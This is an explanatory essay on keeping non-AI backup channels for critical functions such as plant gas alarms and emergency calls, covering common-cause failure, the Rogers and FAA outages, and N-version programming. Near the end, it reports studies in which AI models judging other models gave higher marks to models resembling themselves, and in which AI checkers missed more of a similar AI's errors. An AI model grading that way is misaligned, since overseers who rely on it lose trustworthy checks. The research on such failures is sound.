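# Keeping non-AI fallback channels for critical functions

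## Fallback channels and what AI changes about them

A fallback channel is a second way of performing a critical function when the usual way fails or can't be trusted. A critical function is a task, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor or connecting an emergency call, whose failure can kill people or stop an essential service. A fallback can be worth keeping even if it is slower or cruder than the usual way, like a hospital generator that doesn't light every corridor.

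Most of what engineers know about such backups comes from work on machinery that wears out and software that people wrote line by line. Software that learns its behaviour from data is now used in alarm systems, control rooms and the tools for supervising other AI systems. Operators of plants and telephone networks therefore have to decide whether a backup should be allowed to contain machine-learned software, as well as whether to keep one.

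### One gas alarm, before and after

A flammable-gas detector in a chemical plant's compressor building, for example, used to be connected by a pair of wires to a relay in the control room. When the gas reached a set concentration, the relay closed, a bell rang, and an operator stopped the compressor and ordered everyone out of the building. Today the reading travels over the plant's network with thousands of others to a server, where software ranks the active alarms, merges related ones and writes a few lines of summary for the operator's screen.

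Each arrangement is a channel, meaning the complete path from sensing to action, including the power, network and people along it. The primary channel is the one that normally does the job. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defines a safety system just as broadly in its guidance on control systems. The system includes everything a safety function needs in order to work, such as power supplies and any operator who has to act. If the plant relies on the gas alarm for safety, the ranking software became part of the safety system when someone put it in the path, whether or not anyone intended it.

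A demand is an occasion when somebody needs the function, in this case a gas leak. Demands may come years apart, so a channel can be broken for a long time before anyone finds out.

The relay follows a rule that fits on one line. *OperAItor* (2026), a proposal for having AI agents run a chemical process, gives the usual form: a high alarm with limit *L* and margin *h* comes on when the reading reaches *L* and clears only when the reading drops below *L − h*, so that it does not flicker near the limit. A technician can check the whole rule by raising and lowering the reading. The summarising software, by contrast, is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. Its summary of the gas alarm may depend on every other alarm active at that moment, and a tester can check only a sample of the combinations.

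AI mediation means placing a learned component between a signal and the person or machine that must act on it. Much mediation involves no AI. For example, HSE describes fixed rules that hide a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm has come on. These rules are meant to prevent alarm floods, in which alarms arrive faster than a person can deal with them. There is a real need to reduce alarms. *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) credits operations management software with that reduction. Getting twenty times as many alarms would not obviously make an operator safer.

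Language models can write text as well as filter alerts. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system for the engineers who keep large cloud services running. More than a dozen critical alerts can remain after filtering, so a language model writes a summary with probable faults and remedies, and lists up to five of the most relevant alerts. If the chemical plant used the same design, the list would leave out a gas alarm that the model ranked sixth.

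### What does not count as a fallback channel

If the plant keeps the old bell, with its own detector, wires and power supply, the bell is a fallback channel. It cannot show the operator which flange is leaking, but it can alert people to leave the building.

A second server running the same ranking software protects against a burnt-out power supply but not against a bad ranking, because the same model with the same input will probably produce the same bad ranking again. HSE warns that identical control processors which check one another are "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure", meaning that a single event can disable both.

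A fail-safe design is not a substitute for a fallback channel either. It puts equipment in a safe state when there is a fault or a loss of power or signal. For example, compressed air holds a valve open, and a spring shuts it if the air supply fails. This works well when a fault shows up as a loss, but a summariser that leaves out the gas alarm has lost neither power nor signal, so the safe state is not triggered. Some functions also have no safe state. A failed emergency call has not connected, even if the equipment shut down safely. Shutting down a chemical plant has drawbacks too. Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that a shutdown loses production and forces the plant through the stops and restarts in which accidents are concentrated.

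A protection system does nothing in normal operation and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. The plant would have had one if it had wired its gas detector straight to the compressor's power switch. Such a system can make a missed alarm much less dangerous. But stopping a compressor and warning the people beside it are separate functions, and a plant with an excellent automatic stop may still have only one way to tell people to leave.

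A person who approves the AI system's decisions is part of the primary channel, though it is easy to count them as a fallback. They see only what the software passes on, so if its summary omits a gas alarm, they have no decision about the alarm to approve or refuse. They become part of a fallback channel if the plant provides instruments and switches that bypass the software and they still know how to use them.

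### The layers in a chemical plant

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, teaches a standard order of protective layers for plants. The first is the design of the process. The second is the basic control system, which adjusts valves and heaters to keep pressure and temperature where they should be. If the pressure climbs anyway, an alarm calls the operator. If the operator does not lower it, the protection system automatically shuts the plant down. If the pressure still rises, it pushes open a relief valve. The last layers are dikes, which contain spills, and an emergency response.

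*Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) classes gas detection as "after-the-event" protection because it starts to matter once gas has escaped, when several earlier layers of protection have failed or never applied. The alarm that most needs to get through may therefore arrive among many others.

Layers of protection can also be missing. IChemE's worked example is a storage tank for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal in 1984. The example lists temperature control, critical alarms, a relief system and a flare, but "None" for automatic shutdown. Safety in a plant like that depends much more on whether the alarm reaches someone.

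### Putting numbers on a channel

Engineers rate a channel that waits for rare demands by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when somebody needs it. (For functions in constant use, such as steering a car, they use a failure rate per hour.) Hidden faults build up while the channel sits idle, so, as HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains, the probability rises with time. Regular tests bring it down again. Foord and colleagues give the simplest approximation:

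PFD ≈ *T* / (2 × MTTF)

where *T* is the interval between tests and MTTF the mean time to failure. A detector that fails once in 50 years on average, with a test every year, has a probability of 1/100. Test it every five years and the figure is 1/20.

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts these failure probabilities into four safety integrity levels, which The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) tabulates. Risk reduction is the inverse of the failure probability, so a channel that fails one time in 100 makes the accident 100 times rarer.

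| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Few functions need a level. Foord and colleagues report that on a fairly typical offshore gas platform, 281 of 300 functions needed none, 18 needed level 1 and one needed level 2.

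People score badly on this scale. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred if training and alarm design receive exceptional care. Foord and colleagues therefore credit an alarm with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, compared with 100 for a typical relief valve.

If the layers fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. For example, if a dangerous pressure surge comes once in ten years, and the alarm fails one time in 10, the trip one time in 200 and the relief valve one time in 100, the vessel bursts about once in two million years. Without the alarm, it bursts ten times as often, about once in 200,000 years, though the other layers still protect it. For the gas leak, there may be no other layers.

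The same arithmetic shows why someone might want AI in the alarm path. If, to use invented figures, the old bell and its detector have a failure probability of 0.01 and the operator 0.1, the whole channel fails on about 11 per cent of leaks. Suppose a summariser replaces the bell and omits the gas alarm 2 per cent of the time, but presents the rest clearly enough to halve the operator's failures. The channel then fails on about 8 per cent of leaks. The summariser could omit one gas alarm in nineteen before the plant was worse off than with the bell. On these figures the plant does best with both the summariser and the bell, with the bell on its own detector. The failure rate is then about 5 per cent, nearly all of it from operator error.

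The 2 per cent figure is the weak point. For a valve, such a figure comes from records of many similar valves. In a worked example, the 61508 Association calculates a failure probability of 0.00129 for an emergency shut-off system with three pressure sensors, duplicated logic and two valves. The valves account for about four-fifths of that probability and the decision-making electronics for about 0.15 per cent. But the calculation covers random hardware faults, and a model that leaves out an alarm has not had a fault of that kind. It may also leave out alarms in the very situations where confusion makes them matter. IEC 61508 deals with software by prescribing how its makers must specify, write and check it, and it is far from clear how a trained model would satisfy such rules.

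When a plant claims that an alarm reduces risk by a factor of more than 10, HSE's guidance calls for the alarm to be independent of the process control system and to stay on view for as long as it is active. It also calls for a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". Text that a language model writes anew each time is hard to reconcile with these requirements.

### How far AI mediation has gone

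Much of the evidence from industry comes from companies selling AI or protection against its risks, so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of its extent. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a vendor's announcement of September 2026, describes agents that flag anomalies in chemical plants before the conventional alarms go off. The agents supplement the fixed alarm limits, which stay in place. Honeywell's AI models go further and act on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies, and the company has demonstrated them live at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026). Part of the sales case is that experienced operators are retiring and less experienced ones can run the plant with the agents'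 help. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, also sees AI moving from supporting roles into the control loop, with some operators of wind, solar and battery farms exploring agents. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, advises operators to keep the ability to run without AI.

The technical results are good enough to explain the enthusiasm. Alhazmi put a general-purpose reasoning model, Claude Sonnet-5, above the basic controls of a simulated chemical plant and called on it when an alarm came on. The model could choose only from a limited set of actions, and a separate program checked each one. The basic controls alone kept the plant within its limits in 24 of 39 episodes. With the model's help, the plant stayed within them in all 39, as it did with a conventional controller that experts had designed for the plant.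 A fixed table of rules, with the same inputs and checking program as the model, also kept the plant within its limits in the 15 episodes where the basic controls had led to a trip. However, it identified the cause in only 2 of those episodes, while the model identified it in all 15. In this simulation, then, the model was useful for diagnosis but was not needed to keep the plant safe.

Outside industry, personal AI agents that read, sort and answer a user's messages create the same arrangement on a small scale. An agent may read a flood warning sent to the user's phone before the user does, or the user may never see it.

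In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that dependence on AI will soon be hard to undo. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It also needs power, water and telecommunications to run, so a blackout could disable the software that helps to end it. As AI displaces workers, fewer people remain who could take over. The three want safeguards in place now, before it becomes "prohibitively costly to reverse course or fix problems".

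Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. This precedent doesn't show how hard it would be to reverse a similar change, which will vary from site to site. A plant that kept its old wiring in place and continued to test it can go back to using a wired bell in an afternoon. A plant that removed the wiring and let the people who knew the system retire will have to rebuild the system and hire people who can run it. The capacity to operate without automation already appears limited. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15 per cent of respondents to an industrial security survey said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours.

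Giving every signal a path that no learned component touches would bring back the alarm floods that the software was meant to cure, and each extra path costs money and can raise false alarms of its own. But with no such paths, the gas alarm would depend on software whose failure rate nobody can yet look up. A sensible place to start is to check what protection remains for each signal if the software fails to pass it on. For the pressure surge, a trip and a relief valve remain. The people in the compressor building may have only the bell, which helps only if it doesn't fail from the same cause as the software.

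## What two channels must not share

The wired bell and the alarm software may look separate on a drawing but get their electricity from the same panel. If the panel fails, a gas leak triggers neither. Engineers have a simple model for estimating how much this kind of sharing raises the chance that both channels fail together, though the numbers that go into it are often unreliable.

### Independence

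Two channels are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other any more likely. Write A for the event that the primary channel fails on a demand, and B for the event that the fallback channel does. Independence means that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

or, equivalently, that P(B given A) is the same as P(B). The second form is the better guide to a backup, since nobody needs the backup until the primary has failed. Suppose a bell rings on 99 of 100 ordinary test days but on only 80 of 100 days when the software is down. The plant should count on the 80.

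A common-cause failure is one event that disables two or more channels at once, such as the loss of the panel. One channel's failure can also cause another's, as when traffic from a failed network link moves to the backup link and overloads it. Or the event that creates the need for the channels may also damage them, as when a fire ruptures a gas pipe and burns both sets of cables. Testing the channels under normal conditions does not measure how likely they are to fail during a leak, which is the probability that matters.

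Even a shared test date can link two channels. If a technician tests both on the same day each year, both are most likely to fail in the weeks before the next test. If each channel's failure probability rises in a straight line from zero between tests and averages *p*, the two fail together with probability 4/3 × *p*², rather than the *p*² found by multiplying the averages. Testing them six months apart reduces this to 5/6 × *p*².

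### The beta-factor model

That effect is small compared with common causes, which engineers usually represent by a single number, β. It is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. Take two identical channels, either of which is enough by itself, and let each fail on demand with probability *p*. Shared causes account for β*p* of this, and the channel's own faults for the remaining (1 − β)*p*. Both channels fail if a shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail by itself, so

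joint failure ≈ ((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.0095², or about 0.00009, and the second is 0.0005. The total is about 0.00059, compared with 0.0001 under full independence, so the pair is about six times as likely to fail when one failure in twenty has a shared cause.

| β | Joint failure when *p* = 0.01 | Improvement on one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
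| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50 times |
| 0.05 | 0.00059 | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 9 times |
| 0.2 | 0.0021 | 5 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | none |

A second channel cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable the two channels are. Adding a third identical channel hardly helps. With β at 0.05, it lowers the joint failure probability from 0.00059 to 0.00050, because in this model a shared cause disables all three. (Real shared causes sometimes leave one channel working, and more elaborate models account for that.) Keeping two channels and cutting β to 0.01 would lower the probability to 0.0002. A plant that can afford only one improvement should probably separate its existing channels.

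### Where β comes from

Analysts can estimate β from failure records or with a checklist. Nuclear operators have pooled failure records for pumps, valves and generators for decades, and an analyst can divide the number of failures that struck several units together by the total. IEC 61508, the safety standard behind the integrity levels, includes a checklist that gives points for measures such as separate cable routes, different technologies and staggered maintenance. The score converts to a β between 0.5 and 10 per cent.

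Counting joint failures works badly for new technology because they are rare. In the worked example, a shared cause defeats both channels once in 2,000 demands. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher, an analyst would need about 6,000 demands in a row without a joint failure. A plant that has one gas leak a year will never see that many, and the supplier of a learned component may replace the model several times before the first version has a useful record.

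The checklist is weak in a different way, because its points reflect experience with hardware. Separate cable routes are no evidence of whether two models will misread the same situation. A β of 5 per cent for a pair that includes a language model is closer to a guess than a measurement. But it is still possible to calculate how wrong the guess can be before it matters. With *p* at 0.01, the pair stays within safety integrity level 3 until β reaches about 9 per cent. For channels as different as a bell and a language model, it is clearer to drop β, list the shared causes of failure and add up their probabilities.

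### What channels come to share

Nobody sets out to give two alarms the same clock. A designer specifies separate systems, and years later someone in the IT department points both at one time server because one is easier to look after than two. Each decision of this kind is sensible and saves money. Here are some results that a plant might not discover until the day of the leak:

| Shared item | An event that could silence both bell and software |
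|---|---|
| Power | A breaker trips in the panel that feeds both |
| Network | A faulty device floods the plant network, which now also carries the bell's signal |
| Clock | A time server gives the wrong date, and equipment on both channels rejects its security certificates as expired |
| Login system | The password server fails while both channels are in maintenance mode, and nobody can switch them back on |
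| Sensor | Dirt blocks the one gas detector that serves both |
| Supplier | One company makes both controllers and sends the same faulty update to each |
| Maintenance crew | A technician calibrates both detectors with the wrong test gas on the same morning |

Real failures show that the list is too short.

### The Rogers outage

Rogers Communications runs one of Canada's national telephone and internet networks. On 8 July 2022 its staff were on the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to the core network, the central routers that carried all its traffic. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review published by the Canadian telecommunications regulator, traces the outage to a filter that staff deleted at 4:43 a.m. while tidying configuration files. The filter had limited how much routing information the outer routers sent to the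 core. The core routers had no overload limit of their own and began to fail within two minutes of the deletion. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day.

Mobile and home services reached customers through different equipment, but both depended on the core, so a household that kept a Rogers landline in case its Rogers mobile failed lost both. The mobile system's duplicate sites in each region also needed the core. Public warnings had the same weakness, because many Rogers customers relied on the company's network for phone, television and radio alerts. Government alerts reached Rogers's message centre but went no further, the company's cable television was down, and most of its television and radio stations could not receive the alerts.

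The engineers' repair network also ran over the core, and the operations centre had no connection from another carrier, so Rogers had to send people to the routers. Its staff carried Rogers phones and couldn't talk to each other properly until the company sent them competitors' SIM cards. Without the routers' error logs, they took about 14 hours to find the cause. A probability of failure on demand that covered only the equipment carrying calls would not reveal this kind of sharing, even though a longer repair makes it more likely that someone will need an ambulance during the outage.

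Emergency calls did have a fallback, since a phone that finds no signal from its own network will normally place a 9-1-1 call through a competitor's. But Rogers's radio masts were still transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G service while the core was intermittently up, and some newer phones switched networks by themselves. A large proportion of customers could not reach 9-1-1 at all. The competing networks were independent of the Rogers core, but most phones would switch to them only after losing Rogers's signal, so callers would probably have been better off if the masts had lost power.

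Rogers had initially rated the upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the sixth phase's rating to low, so the deletion did not require laboratory testing. Anyone who estimates β from a short run of success can underestimate it in the same way.

Xona Partners did not consider the shared core a design flaw. Many large carriers make the same choice, which balances cost against performance. Rogers has since built a separate management network, bought backup links from other carriers and given its incident teams phones that work on other networks. Rogers told the CRTC in a July 2026 letter, listed in the regulator's *General Information* docket on the outage, that it had carried out all the recommended measures. Separating the mobile core from the home-service core is a much bigger job and was still under way when the reviewers reported.

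### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. No AI was involved, but people were suspicious because the agency had recently begun to introduce SMART, an AI-based system that recommends ways to manage air traffic. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that officials and the system's maker denied any connection. According to the FAA, SMART does not feed the air traffic control system.

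*FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (Halldale, 2026) attributes the trouble to a flood of data on the FAA's telecommunications network, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The flood disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft en route. Investigators found the excess traffic at two remote sites, a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked both sites.

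Those involved dispute who was at fault. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House committee that a technician had failed to install a new router at El Dorado in October, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). On 13 November the technician tried again, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line, and forced the change through. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed a misconfigured router instead. L3Harris (2026) describes an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre. HPE, which made the device that L3Harris installed, says the device worked exactly as configured, according to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). The FAA, Duffy and L3Harris agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed a shared network.

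The backups had mixed results. Bedford, quoted in ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026), said that the forced change set off "a cascading event on a backup copper line" and that the flood spread from there. The spare line was meant to protect one site from a broken cable, but because it joined the same network as everything else, it also let a local fault spread. A neighbouring control centre is also a poor backup when the same flood has reached it.

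About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to aircraft and track them. Stopping departures also reduced the number of aircraft the surviving equipment had to handle each hour. The FAA's statement does not explain why those radios and feeds survived. It may have been luck, and their survival is a reason to rely on them next time only if they were designed to be independent.

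The FAA blames its old network, not its modernisation programme, but the new router was part of that programme. Rogers was also in the middle of an upgrade. During a changeover, old and new equipment have to work together, sometimes in combinations that nobody has tested. An operator who keeps an old channel as a backup for a new one may have to run both together permanently. The FAA has had this problem before. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) describes a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights. The transportation department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris.

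### A government order as a common cause

Two channels can depend on the same legal permission as well as the same cable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and users did not regain access until 1 July. Lawfare covers the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A plant that used one of these models to summarise its alarms and the other to check the summaries would have lost both on the same day, even if they ran in different data centres on different power supplies.

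The usual estimates of β leave out events like this, which may be more important than the ones they include. Nineteen days is about 5 per cent of a year. Suppose, for illustration, that such a withdrawal happens once in ten years. Two channels that both need the withdrawn models are then unavailable together about 0.5 per cent of the time, ten times the contribution of common causes in the worked example. One event cannot establish a rate, and the true figure could be far lower. A withdrawal is also obvious, so the plant can post a guard in the compressor building or stop the machine until the models return, which it cannot do about a fault that nobody has noticed.

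A model from another American company would have kept working in June, but the same department could issue an order against that company too. A model that the plant stores and runs on its own computers is harder to take away, though a government could still forbid its use. The order would not have affected the wired bell.

### Tracing dependencies

Xona Partners' advice to other carriers includes separate repair networks, phones from a second provider and practice in handling failures. Together with the other two cases, it suggests a procedure that a small team could apply to the gas alarm in a day or two, apart from the tests:

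1. Write down what has to happen, and how fast. For example, everyone in the compressor building must receive the order to leave within one minute of the gas reaching its limit.
2. List every part of each channel, from the detector to the person who has to move.
3. For each part, ask what it needs in order to work, and ask the same about each answer. The summarising software needs a server, which needs cooling, a login system and the correct time. If the model runs elsewhere, it also needs an internet link, a supplier and that supplier's permission to offer it. Stop at anything that has its own supply on site or that nobody at the plant can change.
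4. Do the same for noticing a failure, switching over and making repairs. Include the phones, passwords and drawings that people would use.
5. List the likely causes of a leak, such as fire or maintenance work, and check whether any of them would damage both channels.
6. Mark everything that appears in both channels. Either separate it or estimate how often it fails, and add that figure to the joint failure probability.
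7. Switch off each shared item in a test, with other protection in place. Then try a partial failure, such as a slow network or a server that accepts messages and does nothing with them.
8. Repeat the exercise after every upgrade, and while an upgrade is in progress.

Step 2 shows that both channels in the gas alarm rely on the same operator to order people out, because the bell rings in the control room and the summary appears on a screen there. In the invented figures used earlier for the plant with both channels, the operator fails on 5 per cent of leaks, the software path (including its detector) on about 3 per cent, and the bell on 1 per cent. If the software path and the bell fail independently, both fail on only 0.03 per cent of leaks, so almost all the remaining danger comes from the operator they share.

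A second bell in the compressor building, on the same relay as the first, would warn people directly. If they leave when they hear it, the warning fails only when both the wired channel and the operator, or the software the operator is then relying on, fail, which happens on about 0.08 per cent of leaks. If the electrical panel is dead on one leak in a thousand, the warning fails on another 0.1 per cent of leaks, more than from all the other causes together, and the next thing to buy is a battery for the wired detector, relay and bells.

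## Whether different designs fail differently

Two gas alarms at a plant can have separate detectors, power, networks and crews, and still both stop sounding during the same leak because their designers made the same mistake. One common type of gas detector burns a little of the gas, which takes oxygen. In a very dense cloud there is too little oxygen, so the reading falls. Two programmers at different companies who don't know this may each write software that cancels the alarm when the reading drops, so that in a large enough leak both alarms stop when the gas is thickest.

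Separating equipment does not protect against a mistake like that. The usual remedy is diversity, which means using different designs, methods or makers so that the channels do not share faults. An engineer can require diversity in a contract, but cannot guarantee that the channels will then fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed. Advocates assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

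Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

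Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only 7 inputs in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

The shared faults turned up at both universities, so where the students studied did not explain the overlap. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same errors as the others.

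Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students criticized the experiment as a casual classroom exercise with a small problem and too little testing. They said UCLA's more disciplined process had produced few shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA had counted identical faults in the program text and published no test of whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Faults that look unrelated can still cause failures on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

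Knight and Leveson have the stronger statistical argument. Their programs were only a few hundred lines long and written by students, so they may not represent industrial software, but UCLA's programmers were students too. Their original conclusion was also narrower than its reputation suggests, since it covered one problem and left open whether N-version programming was worth using.

The same data suggest that combining different versions can improve reliability. The average failure probability is 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 when three versions vote, which is about 17 times lower. Had the versions failed independently, their individual failure counts imply it would have been about 0.000001. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cautions that these are averages, and that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

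### Why isolated teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately developed programs might fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and they tend to be hard for every development team.

Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. It is roughly the share of all the programs that competent teams might write that would get *x* wrong. The average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ], is the chance that one version fails. If two teams work in complete isolation, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

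P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two failure probabilities. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. This variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even perfectly isolated teams will produce programs that tend to fail together.

Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and the other 1 per cent are hard, with θ = 0.9. Then

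one version fails: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01

both versions fail: 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9² ≈ 0.008

Each version fails about 1 per cent of the time, and both fail together about 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent if their failures were independent. When the first version fails, there is a 90 per cent chance that the input was a hard one, so the second version also fails about 81 per cent of the time. The backup is therefore most likely to fail when the plant has to rely on it. A tester who happened to try only easy inputs would find that each program rarely failed and that the two almost never failed together.

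Littlewood and colleagues point out that the model can't predict the reliability of a new system. Estimating θ for even one input would require commissioning many versions and counting how many failed on it. The model still shows that keeping two teams apart does not justify multiplying the failure probabilities of the versions they build.

### Designs with different weaknesses

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both teams draw from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, so that an input that is hard for method A need not be hard for method B. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

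P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case both versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, suppose that a different 1 per cent of inputs is hard for method B, and that A's hard inputs are easy for B. Each version still fails about 1 per cent of the time, but both fail on only about one input in 50,000, compared with one in 10,000 under independence and one in 123 when the same inputs are hard for both methods.

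Two types of gas detector can complement each other because they fail under different conditions. An infrared detector measures how much light the gas absorbs, so it works in a dense cloud where a detector that burns the gas fails for lack of oxygen. However, it cannot detect hydrogen, which the burning type can. For the same reason, a wired bell is a good backup for alarm software, since 300 other active alarms may cause a summariser to make mistakes but don't make a relay less likely to close. Writing a second version of a program in a different language helps much less, because both teams still have to understand the same geometry.

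### A second AI as the backup

The plant could instead buy a second language model, with a different internal design, from another company and have it read the same alarms. But Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a change of supplier is weak evidence of independence, because suppliers train their models on much of the same public material. Ghanem proposes measuring how much two AIs' failures overlap when one checks the other's work. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the other AI's errors, divided by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means independence. If a checker misses 40 per cent of the other AI's errors and 10 per cent of errors from elsewhere, the ratio is 4.

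The closest test so far is a repeat of the 1986 experiment, with AI programmers in place of human ones. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models between them and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Over a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. That is a smaller excess than among the human programmers, but the programs again shared mistakes. Many of them, across different suppliers and programming languages, drew the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

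Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they found that in about 66 per cent of the remaining pairs, the two programs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. This rose to about 72 per cent on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which is worrying for a backup that has to work in unusual conditions. Using different models to write the programs reduced shared failures, but rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

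Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

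The 60 per cent figure is not the chance that a second model errs when the first one does. A gas alarm should either sound or not, so two models that are both wrong about it always agree. The plant therefore needs to know how often both are wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models mark other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One large model judged a small model from its own family to be right 71 per cent of the time and a rival to be right 67 per cent of the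 time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known correct answers, the small model scored 41 per cent and the rival 51 per cent.

The models in these two studies are now old, and today's models may differ in their mistakes more or less than those did. As models' mistakes become more similar, adding a second model helps less than its own accuracy suggests. This doesn't necessarily mean that two better models fail together more often overall, because each fails less often.

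### How many errors a second model catches

A backup doesn't have to be independent to be useful. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, majority voting among three programs cut average failures by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131 per million inputs. About 68 per cent of the trios never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs.

These averages combine very different results. Voting dealt very well with one program that failed 10,469 times, because the other two in its trio could outvote it. But the trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, roughly as many as a typical faulty program had on its own. Voting did not stop the circle error when two of the three programs contained it.

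The gain was smaller across the 224 problems. Nogueira and colleagues found that a single program was fully correct 88 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for three programs voting together and 91 per cent for five. Using five programs therefore removed about a quarter of the failures. The improvement was 44 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, but only 24 per cent when all five came from the same model.

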